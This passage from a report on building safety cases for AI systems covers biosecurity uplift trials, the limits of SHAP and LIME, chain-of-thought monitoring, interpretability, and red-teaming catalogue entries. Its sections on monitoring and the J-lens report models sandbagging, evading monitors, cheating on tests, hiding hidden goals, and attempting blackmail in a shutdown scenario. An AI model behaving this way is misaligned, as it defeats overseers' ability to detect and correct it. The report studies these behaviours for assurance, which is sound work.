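That interval is the most important number for a safety case. The data are compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to about 2.6 times as much. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is some evidence against a very large effect, since an increase of more than 2.6 times in the completion rate lies outside the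 interval, but it does not show that AI gave no help.

Researchers usually design trials to look for evidence against the assumption that there is no effect. With that design, a developer who wants to claim that a model gives no dangerous help would pass most easily by running a tiny trial, because ten participants would almost never produce a statistically significant difference. For a safety claim, the developer should instead state in advance how much help would be unacceptable, and run a trial large enough to rule that amount out.

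Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis planned after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

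Participants' skill at using the models also limited the results. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. More practised users might have got more out of the same models. On the other hand, the laboratory already had the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to carry out the whole process. These differences work in opposite directions, so the trial is not clearly a worst case or a best case. Hong and colleagues advise against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

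AISI's own research is more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because writing instructions and carrying them out are different tasks, and AI may help far more with the first. The trial by Hong and colleagues would give little support to a developer's claim that its model doesn't help novices with planning. It would better support a claim that the model doesn't help them with practical laboratory work, but only for models from the middle of 2025. Two newer models became available to participants in the last weeks of the trial, too late for it to show much about either.

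## What can explanation methods show?

A test shows how often a system fails, but usually not why. Suppose the sepsis tool caught most of last winter's cases by relying on how often nurses ordered blood tests. It could pass a silent run and then get worse when the hospital changed its ordering rules. An explanation method estimates what led a model to its outputs, so it might reveal that dependence before the rules changed. Whether it can also support a claim that the tool is safe or fair depends on what the explanation describes and whether the description is accurate.

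### Explainable is a different claim from safe

Ward's distinction between local and global explanations matters for any claim about the whole tool. A local explanation that gives a patient's sex a score of zero applies only to that patient, while the claim that the tool doesn't use sex applies to every patient it will be used on. Averaging the scores from many local explanations can hide the effect of sex. If sex raises the estimate by 5 points for half the patients and lowers it by 5 points for the rest, the average score is zero although sex changes every estimate. Averaging the scores without their signs would give 5, but still only for the patients in the sample.

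"Ward doctors can understand why the tool raised an alert" is a claim about explainability. The hospital could test it by showing doctors some explanations and asking them to predict how the tool would respond to different readings. Accurate predictions would support the claim but would not establish the tool's miss rate. For example, a tool that raised an alert only for temperatures above 39 °C would be easy to explain but would miss every septic patient without a high fever.

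McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, start with the people who want an explanation and list six purposes it can serve: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. The purpose and timing determine which kind of explanation would help. The table gives some of their examples.

| Who wants it | When | What for | Kind of explanation |
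|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator approving a system | Before deployment | Confidence, compliance | Global |
| An accident investigator | After an incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | Local and global |
| A clinician using the system | With the prediction | Confidence, control, challenge | Local and global |
| A patient affected by it | With the prediction | Challenge | Local |

McDermid and colleagues see two main roles for explanations in an assurance case. Before deployment, explanations can help justify the choice of model and training data to a regulator. After deployment, local explanations of critical predictions could supply evidence for a case that the team keeps updating as the system runs. McDermid and colleagues expect these roles to grow because they doubt that assurance for machine learning will become as rigorous as it is for conventional software.

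Explanation methods describe how a model arrives at a prediction, but they don't supply good reasons for accepting it. SHAP might show that a patient's age added 4 points to a model's sepsis estimate, but the people who chose the data and trained the model would have to answer whether age should count.

### Two networks with the same accuracy

The clinical example concerns patients on mechanical ventilators in intensive care. Doctors have to judge when a patient is ready to breathe without the machine, and the model predicts whether the patient will be ready within the next hour. The developers trained two kinds of neural network on data from 1,839 admissions, tuned them on another 229 and evaluated them on 231. The convolutional network (CNN) was right 86.5% of the time and the other deep network (DNN) 87.1%, so there was little reason to prefer either on accuracy.

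McDermid and colleagues then applied DeepLIFT, a method that scores inputs by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input. In the CNN, ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, while age and gender mattered more in the DNN. The CNN also gave more weight to factors clinicians normally consider, such as the patient's depth of breathing and the ventilator settings.

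They warn against concluding that the CNN is the fairer model, because a model without access to a protected characteristic can still be biased, and removing the characteristic sometimes makes the bias worse. They argue that the scores help a regulator ask the right questions. One such question is whether either network makes more mistakes for older patients, which the developers could answer by counting mistakes in each age group.

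The CNN's agreement with clinical knowledge is a reason to prefer it, but not a strong one. The comparison depends on DeepLIFT describing both networks accurately, and the example doesn't test whether the CNN performs better at a new hospital, where relying on clinically sensible factors should help.

### How LIME and SHAP work

DeepLIFT works only on neural networks. LIME and SHAP can explain any model, because they need only to change the inputs and observe the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To explain one prediction, it proceeds as follows:

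1. It creates many variants of the patient's record by changing some of the inputs.
2. It runs the model on each variant.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is higher the closer the variant is to the real patient.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results.
5. It presents the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

If f is the original model, g is the simple model and w(z) is the weight of variant z, the fit minimises the sum of w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over the variants, usually with a penalty for using many inputs.

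The result depends on which variants count as close. Suppose the sepsis tool estimates a 5% risk for heart rates below 110 and 35% above, and the patient's heart rate is 120. Variants between 115 and 125 all get 35%, so if nearly all the weight goes to them, the coefficient is close to zero and heart rate appears irrelevant. If variants from 80 to 160 count, the coefficient is positive. Both coefficients describe the model correctly over their own range, but a doctor who sees only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

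SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's estimate and the average one. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the score of input i is:

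φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when i becomes known in addition to the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S would come before i if the inputs became known one at a time in random order. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one input, and 1/3 for the set with both other inputs.

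SHAP's software approximates these scores to save time. McDermid and colleagues describe two versions. KernelSHAP uses a weighted linear regression inspired by LIME and works on any model. TreeSHAP is faster but works only on models built from decision trees.

### One model, two explanations

The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). A model normally needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose values to replace the unknown ones. Two reasonable choices can give different explanations of the same prediction.

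A model might have two inputs, x1 and x2, and output x1. The inputs are equal for everyone, with a mean of 0, and both equal 1 for the patient in question. An explanation method can replace an unknown input with values from the whole population or only from people who match the patient on the known inputs.

| | Whole population | Matching people |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x1 known) | 1 | 1 |
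| v(x2 known) | 0 | 1 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of x2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The methods disagree only in the third row, where only x2 = 1 is known. The expected output is 0 under the first choice, because x1 averages 0 in the whole population, and 1 under the second, because everyone with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1. With two inputs, the formula gives x2 a score of ½ × [v(x2) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(x1)]. This is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 under the first choice and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 under the second.

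Now suppose that x2 records a patient's ethnic group and x1 is a score based on their postcode. The developer claims that the model doesn't use ethnicity and cites the first explanation, (1, 0). This is correct in that the model's formula doesn't contain x2, but its estimates for the two groups are exactly those of a model that used only ethnicity. A critic who cites the second explanation, (0.5, 0.5), is right that the output tracks ethnicity but hasn't shown that the model uses it, because a model that output x2 without using the postcode score would get the same explanation.

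Another weakness of the first choice is that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0. A third model, 11x1 − 10x2, gives every real person the same estimate as the original because the inputs are always equal, but its scores under the first choice are 11 and −10. A regulator might find those scores alarming, even though using this model would not change any patient's treatment.

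The developer and the critic therefore need to settle which claim they are arguing about, because each claim needs its own check and neither explanation replaces those checks. To check that the model does not use ethnicity, the developer can inspect the formula, or alter that input alone and see whether any estimate changes. To check that patients fare equally well whatever their ethnicity, the hospital has to compare miss rates between the groups.

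### Testing the explanations

Since 2018, researchers have also tested whether explanation methods describe models accurately. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues examined methods that highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier's output. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. In the other, they retrained the network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

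Randomising the network's upper layers changed the maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM, but hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A doctor could find such a map convincing because it outlines the tumour, even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

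These experiments' results for particular methods are now mainly of historical interest, since they covered image classifiers of the time and did not include LIME or SHAP. The test remains useful because it takes little compute and a failure is informative. Passing is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can respond to the network's weights and still give a wrong picture of what the network does.

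In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model would respond if an input changed. The result applies to reasonably flexible models and to methods with two properties. The method's scores must add up to the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and its scores for a sum of models must equal the sums of its scores for the individual models. SHAP has both properties.

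A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose its average estimate is 5%, and its estimate for a patient with a heart rate of 120 is 35%. Heart rate's score must be 30 points, because it is the only input. The score would be the same whether the estimate rose further at a heart rate of 125 or fell to 20%. A nurse who took the score to mean that a faster heart rate would raise the estimate could therefore be wrong.

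Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. This also works well for assurance. A hospital that wants to claim that a higher lactate level never lowers the risk estimate should raise the lactate level in thousands of records and check whether the estimate ever drops. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar case with a different outcome, suit assurance because they can be checked in the same way. Anyone with access to the tool can test the statement "with a lactate level of 2, there would have been no alert" by changing the lactate level to 2 and running the tool once.

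Marques-Silva and Huang object to Shapley values in particular. In *Explainability Is Not a Game* (2024), they argue that exact Shapley scores can give no importance to an input that determines the prediction and a lot to one that is irrelevant to it. The objection therefore does not depend on errors in approximation. A small model illustrates it. It has two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, and all four combinations are equally common:

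| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 because a = 1, and b makes no difference. The average output is 1.5, and the expected output is 1 if only a is known and 0.5 if only b is known. Learning a first lowers the expected output by 0.5, while learning a after b raises it by 0.5. These changes cancel, so a gets a score of 0, while b gets −0.5.

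SHAP scores seem correct for their purpose, which is to divide up the difference from the average rather than to identify what fixes the output. But a score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the input, and this matters for a safety case. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva try to fix this in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) by keeping Shapley's formula and changing v(S). For instance, v(S) could be 1 if knowing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the small model, input a then scores 1 and input b scores 0. Establishing such guarantees for a large network is much harder than averaging its outputs.

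### What a model writes down

A language model processes thousands of words of input and often takes many steps to reach an answer, so a score for each word doesn't explain much. Developers rely more on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage.

If a model writes that it will hide a failed test and then hides it, that is strong evidence of a problem. The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the model may not write down everything that affects its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that this weakness is growing. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating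 information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning.

OpenAI gives two reasons to be somewhat reassured. The findings come largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitors, so they mostly show what it can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning, since harder tasks would force it to write more of its reasoning down.

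The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This could well reflect better behaviour, but if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, the two findings are hard to separate. Suppose each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. A safety case that cites the lower count needs separate evidence that the monitor works equally well on both models, for example from planting known misbehaviour in records from each.

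A developer can still use the chain of thought to argue more narrowly that the model could not carry out a certain kind of sabotage without reasoning about it in writing. The developer could test whether the model manages the task with its written reasoning switched off. This makes the claim an inability argument, which faces all the problems of eliciting what a model can do. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

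### What a model does not write down

One candidate is to examine the numbers inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for each piece of text. The J-lens translates that vector into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later:

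1. Researchers measure how a tiny change in the vector at a given layer would change the vectors at the final layer. The table of these effects is the Jacobian.
2. They average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text.
3. They multiply a new vector by this average and apply the model's own last step, which turns vectors into scores for words.
4. They read the words with the highest scores.

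The researchers also changed the vectors to find out whether these words play a part in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens although neither the question nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than a word list alone because it shows that the pattern affects the answer.

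The most interesting experiment for safety puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, that result alone would put the blackmail rate in this scenario below 1.7% with 95% confidence. But the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns for such words, the share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7%.

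The experiment is a defeater for the clean result, because the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. It does not show that the model would blackmail someone in 7% of real cases, since suppressing the patterns may have changed other things too. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises a related doubt in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The intervention may partly have stopped the model from producing words like "test", which could have changed what it did next, though he still expects a real effect.

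Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so its output could be checked against a known answer. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the J-lens output at the start of the model's responses included words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly ever appeared for a normal model. Another model had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scored its training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens output even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for the comparison model.

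These results are encouraging, but an auditor of a new model would not know which words to look for. In the first model, the words also appeared after it had trained on documents describing how to cheat, but before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The J-lens may therefore not reliably distinguish a model that has read a lot about cheating from one that cheats.

A J-lens readout without alarming words shows even less. Anthropic gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns that the J-lens reads. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it was using information about the language that the J-lens didn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass these patterns in the same way, and they decline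 to claim that monitoring with the J-lens would be sufficient. The method also names only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and some of its readouts make no sense to people.

Nanda's commentary includes a replication of the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so the evidence for them does not come only from Anthropic's work with its own models. He was less persuaded that the method is reliable in practice. He expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives, and considers it more useful for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour than for confirming them.

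### Using explanations in a case

Nanda's distinction applies equally to older methods. If SHAP gives a high score to the hour at which a nurse took a patient's blood, the hospital has a hypothesis, which it can test by rerunning the tool with only the hour changed. If the estimate drops from 35% to 12%, the hospital has found a fault, and the finding no longer depends on SHAP being accurate. SHAP was useful because it helped the hospital choose which of perhaps 40 inputs to test.

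An explanation can also corroborate a test result. Suppose the tool has passed the silent run described earlier, which raised the probability of the miss-rate claim from 0.5 to 0.90. SHAP then shows that the tool relies mostly on sensible clinical inputs. If a good tool would produce such an explanation 90% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. If the two results are independent given whether the claim is true, the probability rises to 0.92. These figures are invented, but a modest gain is realistic because many tools that use sensible inputs still miss too many patients. The explanation might add more to a claim that the tool will keep working after the hospital changes its routines, which the silent run hardly addresses.

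Claims that something never happens are the hardest to support with explanation methods. The exception is when the model is transparent, like the version of the sepsis tool that adds up points for five vital signs. Anyone could read its formula and confirm that it does not include ethnicity. The tool could still serve some ethnic groups worse than others, because vital signs, like postcodes, can reflect ethnicity. Some researchers argue that critical decisions should use only transparent models. McDermid and colleagues disagree because simple models may perform worse, and they would weigh that loss against the need to understand the system.

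## What should a catalogue entry record?

A hospital choosing a technique will probably read its catalogue entry and perhaps one of the linked papers. The entry is therefore the best place to warn that 300 failed attacks don't bound an attacker's success rate, or that a SHAP score of zero doesn't mean the model ignores an input. Without such warnings, the hospital may rely on the technique for a claim that the technique can't support, and discover the mistake only when a reviewer rejects the case or a patient comes to harm.

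### The red-teaming entry as published

The Alan Turing Institute's entry on red teaming describes specialists who attack an AI system to find flaws, harmful outputs and ways around its safety measures. It gives one example for each of three goals. For safety, testers try to make a content moderation system produce harmful output. For reliability, they probe a medical diagnosis system with unusual and adversarial cases, and for fairness, they test a hiring algorithm with inputs designed to expose hidden bias. The entry then lists five limitations:

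- Red teaming requires expertise in both AI and attack methods, which makes it expensive and hard to scale.
- Testers find only the weaknesses they think of looking for.
- It may take too long for projects with short development cycles.
- The team's attacks may differ from what real attackers or ordinary users do.
- A superficial exercise can make an organisation believe that its system is safer than it is.

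A manager with no technical background could read the entry in two minutes and understand how red teaming differs from testing that a system does what it should. The entry is candid about red teaming's limitations, and its warning about false confidence is the one a safety case writer most needs. The tags in the Alan Turing Institute's list of general techniques also indicate that red teaming works on any type of model and data, and that testers need only black-box access, which means they can use the system but not see inside it.

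But the hospital could not tell from the entry whether its own exercise was superficial, because the entry doesn't specify how long a team should work or what it should write down. The medical example also overstates what the testing can show by describing it as "ensuring the system fails gracefully". That is a claim about every failure the system might have, which no red team can establish.

The description says red teaming reveals non-obvious risks, while RAND's *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, a summary of an expert discussion, lists identifying unknown risks among the method's key limitations. Both may be right, since a team looking for missed sepsis could well discover a kind of patient that nobody had worried about, yet never consider that nurses might stop checking patients who have no alert. RAND's summary also notes that people use the term "red teaming"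 loosely, so two organisations could follow the same entry and do very different things.

### What other schemes ask for

Researchers have designed several forms for documenting a single method or evaluation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes 36 items for describing an explanation method. These cover how the method works, how people use it, how understandable its explanations are, whether it leaks private information and how researchers have validated it. One item is stability, meaning that the method gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input. LIME can fail this test because it varies the input at random. A hospital that knew this would run LIME several times on an alert before citing the result.

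Sokol and Flach also want each fact sheet to state whether it describes an algorithm or a particular piece of software, because software can lose properties that the algorithm has in theory. Their supplementary material includes a fact sheet for LIME. They argue that a list of requirements like theirs could have prevented some of the problems that later studies found in LIME, but they don't test this.

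*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar form for evaluation methods, with 27 questions, some of them mandatory. The questions cover who created an evaluation, what it measures, where its data come from, how it works and how reliable it is. The form also distinguishes evaluations meant for choosing between models from those meant for deciding whether a model is ready for use. The difference matters for a safety case. If faulty items lower every model's benchmark score by 15 points, the benchmark still ranks the models correctly, but it can't show whether a given model is below a danger threshold.

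These two forms describe methods, whereas *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting results. It covers benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological skills in the reports that AI developers publish with new models. Developers should give the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods they used to draw out its abilities. They should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Advance registration prevents developers from moving a threshold after seeing the score.

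McCaslin and colleagues say their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation. A developer could therefore meet every item while honestly describing a poor test.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to avoid forms. Their software collects existing information about benchmarks, test runs and models into one record. It also separates results that people often report under one name. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family.

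Government guidance mostly concerns how to run an evaluation. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* summarises the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, explicitly excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, and the hospital would need help with both.

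| Scheme from | What it documents | What a safety case still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sokol and Flach | An explanation method | The claims about a system that the method can support |
| Bordes and colleagues | An evaluation method | The results for the system in question |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Results in a developer's report | A judgement of whether the test was a good one |
| Reuel and colleagues | Benchmarks, runs and models together | The argument from a score to a claim |
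| NIST | Good practice for automated benchmarks | Guidance on other kinds of evaluation |

### What only a particular run can report

A catalogue can describe a technique in advance, but not how someone will use it. For example, McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark of laboratory protocols. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. An entry on ProtocolQA could warn that guessing raises multiple-choice scores, but a reader would learn only from OpenAI's report that the warning did not apply to its run.

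A fact belongs in the catalogue if it holds for everyone who uses the technique. Anything that varies belongs in the report on the run, and the entry should specify what that report has to contain. For red teaming, it should include:

- the version of the system and the safeguards that were active
- who the testers were, who employed them and how long they worked
- every attempt, including those that failed
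- who decided which behaviour counted as a failure, and how
- any kinds of attack that the team chose not to try

The decision about what counts as a failure is easy to overlook. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the usual exercise with generative AI as four steps: organise a group, give it access, invite it to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results. It treats who gets to define problematic behaviour as unresolved. The vendor's engineers might not count an alert that arrives three hours late as a failure, but a ward doctor would.

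A complete log can be dangerous to publish, because for a chatbot it may amount to a list of working attacks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body and including a statement from that body in the public report. A safety case could cite the statement, and a regulator could still ask for the log.

People who publish benchmark results often leave out such details. Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A catalogue therefore can't list only a model's benchmark score, because the score also depends on who ran the benchmark and how.

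### The specification

The table lists eleven fields for a catalogue entry and an error that each one prevents. The last column gives the closest precedent in a published scheme. "Inferred" means that all or part of the field has no direct precedent in these schemes and follows from the problems with tests and explanations described earlier.

| Field | Error it prevents | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
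| Artefact produced, with its minimum contents | Citing "red teaming" with no log for a reviewer to check | Alan Turing Institute for the type of output; McCaslin and colleagues for the contents |
| Claim it directly supports | Treating a measurement related to fairness as proof of fairness | Alan Turing Institute, as a question for maintainers |
| Claims it does not support | Using a clean red-team result as a failure rate | Bordes and colleagues, in part |
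| Assumptions between the result and a wider claim | Applying a result from other hospitals without checking that they are similar | Sokol and Flach for the method's own assumptions; the rest inferred |
| Systems, data and life-cycle stage | Using a method for neural networks on a points score | Alan Turing Institute |
| Access and expertise | Planning a test that the vendor won't allow or the staff can't run | Alan Turing Institute for expertise; Bordes and colleagues for access |
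| Failure modes and false negatives | Concluding that there are no faults because the test found none | Alan Turing Institute for limitations; false negatives inferred |
| Evidence that the technique works | Trusting a method because many people use it | Alan Turing Institute; Sokol and Flach |
| Methods that share its weaknesses | Counting two tests with the same blind spot as independent | Inferred |
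| Cost | Choosing a test that the team has to abandon halfway | Alan Turing Institute; Sokol and Flach |
| Version, review date and conditions for withdrawal | Continuing to rely on a discredited method | Sokol and Flach for versions; the rest inferred |

The Institute's maintainers could fill in some of these fields with little extra work. Before accepting a technique, they already consider whether there is evidence that it works and whether people understand its assumptions. The red-teaming entry has no place for their answers, so each reader has to investigate the same questions again.

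**Claims it does not support.** An entry should concentrate on the unsupported claims that people are likely to confuse with the supported one. For example, they might take "the red team found no blind spots" to mean "the tool has no blind spots". Bordes and colleagues similarly argue that a clear description of an evaluation's scope lets users know which claims fall outside it. Their example is that a test of mathematical problem-solving gives no information about creative writing, but few people would assume otherwise.

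An entry should record a technique's **assumptions**, which are often missing even from careful work. NIST's *New Report*, which announces a publication on statistical models for evaluation, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rely on implicit assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. If an entry lists the assumptions, the hospital can copy them into its assurance case.

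**False negatives.** A false negative is a fault that the technique misses. The rate of false negatives largely determines how strongly a clean result supports a claim. Suppose the hospital wants to claim that the sepsis tool has no blind spot, meaning a kind of patient whose sepsis it nearly always misses. Before the red team starts, someone creates ten artificial blind spots in a copy of the tool, for instance by suppressing alerts for patients over 80 with a normal temperature. The team finds six. If a real blind spot is as easy to find as the artificial ones, the team would miss it 40% of the time. If the tool had no blind spot, the team would always get a clean result, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1/0.4, or 2.5. That would raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.71.

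A catalogue could collect such detection rates from past exercises to give the hospital a rough idea of what to expect, but they would not replace measuring its own team's rate. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, in which case 2.5 is too high.

**Shared weaknesses.** Suppose the hospital adds a second method that would also detect 60% of blind spots, and it finds none either. If the methods miss blind spots independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, and the probability rises to 0.86. If the same clinicians designed both methods and overlooked the same patients, the second result adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.71. The Institute's database links each technique to related ones, but these links don't show which methods might miss the same blind spots.

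### The red-teaming entry, rewritten

The three published uses involve different systems and claims, so the fields in a single entry can't cover them all. The right-hand column below therefore adapts the medical example to a tool like the hospital's. The cost, dates and threshold for withdrawal are invented.

| Field | Published entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | A tag for the type of evidence | A log of every invented patient, with the tool's version, the testers' names and hours, and who judged each case |
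| Claim directly supported | None stated; three example uses | "This team found these blind spots", or "This team found none in this many hours" |
| Claims not supported | None listed | The tool misses fewer than 10% of cases; it has no other blind spots; staff would notice a missed case |
| Assumptions | Attacks may differ from real use | The invented patients are medically possible, and clinicians agree that they have sepsis |
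| Systems, data, stage | Any model and any data | Tools that accept invented records; before purchase and after each update |
| Access and expertise | Black-box access; AI and security skills | A test copy of the tool; clinicians who treat sepsis; an AI specialist who doesn't work for the vendor |
| Failure modes and false negatives | Testers find only what they think of | Testers may favour textbook cases; plant ten faults and report how many the team finds |
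| Evidence that it works | One course and three research papers | No known detection rate for clinical tools, so a clean result without planted faults is weak evidence |
| Shared weaknesses | None listed | Simulated shifts designed by the same clinicians |
| Cost | "Expensive" and "time-intensive" | 20 to 40 person-days in past exercises |
| Version, review, withdrawal | None shown | Version 2, reviewed October 2026, due again in a year; withdraw support for clean results if teams typically find fewer than a third of planted faults |

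The rewritten entry makes misuse of red teaming easier to spot. If the hospital cited a red-team exercise for the miss-rate claim, a reviewer could point to the line that rules out that use. With the published entry, the reviewer would have to work out the objection alone, and the hospital could reply that the catalogue lists red teaming under reliability.

The expertise field also changes for a sepsis tool. The published limitation mentions skills in AI and attack methods, and the Alan Turing Institute's tags add a requirement for security expertise. These are the right skills for attacking a chatbot, but finding blind spots in a sepsis tool takes clinical knowledge that a security expert would probably lack, such as the fact that the drugs a transplant patient takes can mask a fever.

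The hiring example would need its own entry. If testers submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and get different scores, they have shown that the algorithm can discriminate, but not how often it does or whether it favours one sex overall. An entry on content moderation would also need a threat model describing the assumed attacker, such as a bored teenager or an organised group.

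The published entry is still better for someone who wants to know what red teaming is. The rewritten one is for someone who has a claim to support and is deciding whether to spend 30 days on the method, and the word "expensive" doesn't help much with that decision. Ofcom's discussion paper on red teaming includes a case study of the resources an exercise might require, and entries would benefit from more accounts like it.

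### Who keeps entries up to date?

The Alan Turing Institute credits people who contribute to TEA Techniques and may invite active contributors to join the review team. Its contribution guide includes no date for rechecking entries and no procedure for withdrawing them, so a reader cannot tell an entry that is still correct from one that nobody has looked at since it was accepted.

Sokol and Flach propose keeping fact sheets in a public repository, where the community can revise them and reviewers can check the changes. They think the researchers who design a method and the engineers who implement it are the best people to write its fact sheet. These people know the most about the method, but they also have a reason to play down its weaknesses. It would be sensible for the designers to draft the entry and for someone with no stake in the method to review the fields on failure modes and unsupported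 claims.

A catalogue entry should state conditions for withdrawal separately for each claim, because a fault can make a technique unusable for one purpose but not for another. For instance, leaked answers undermine a benchmark's high scores but not its low ones, so marking the whole benchmark "withdrawn" would also discard the low scores, which are still usable.

### How an assurance case finds out

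When the catalogue is corrected, the assurance cases that already rely on it have to be checked separately. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes how to handle such a change in two phases. In the damage phase, engineers find out which parts of the argument the change affects, and in the recovery phase they repair them. The links in a GSN diagram make the damage phase fairly systematic because they show which claims rely on which evidence.

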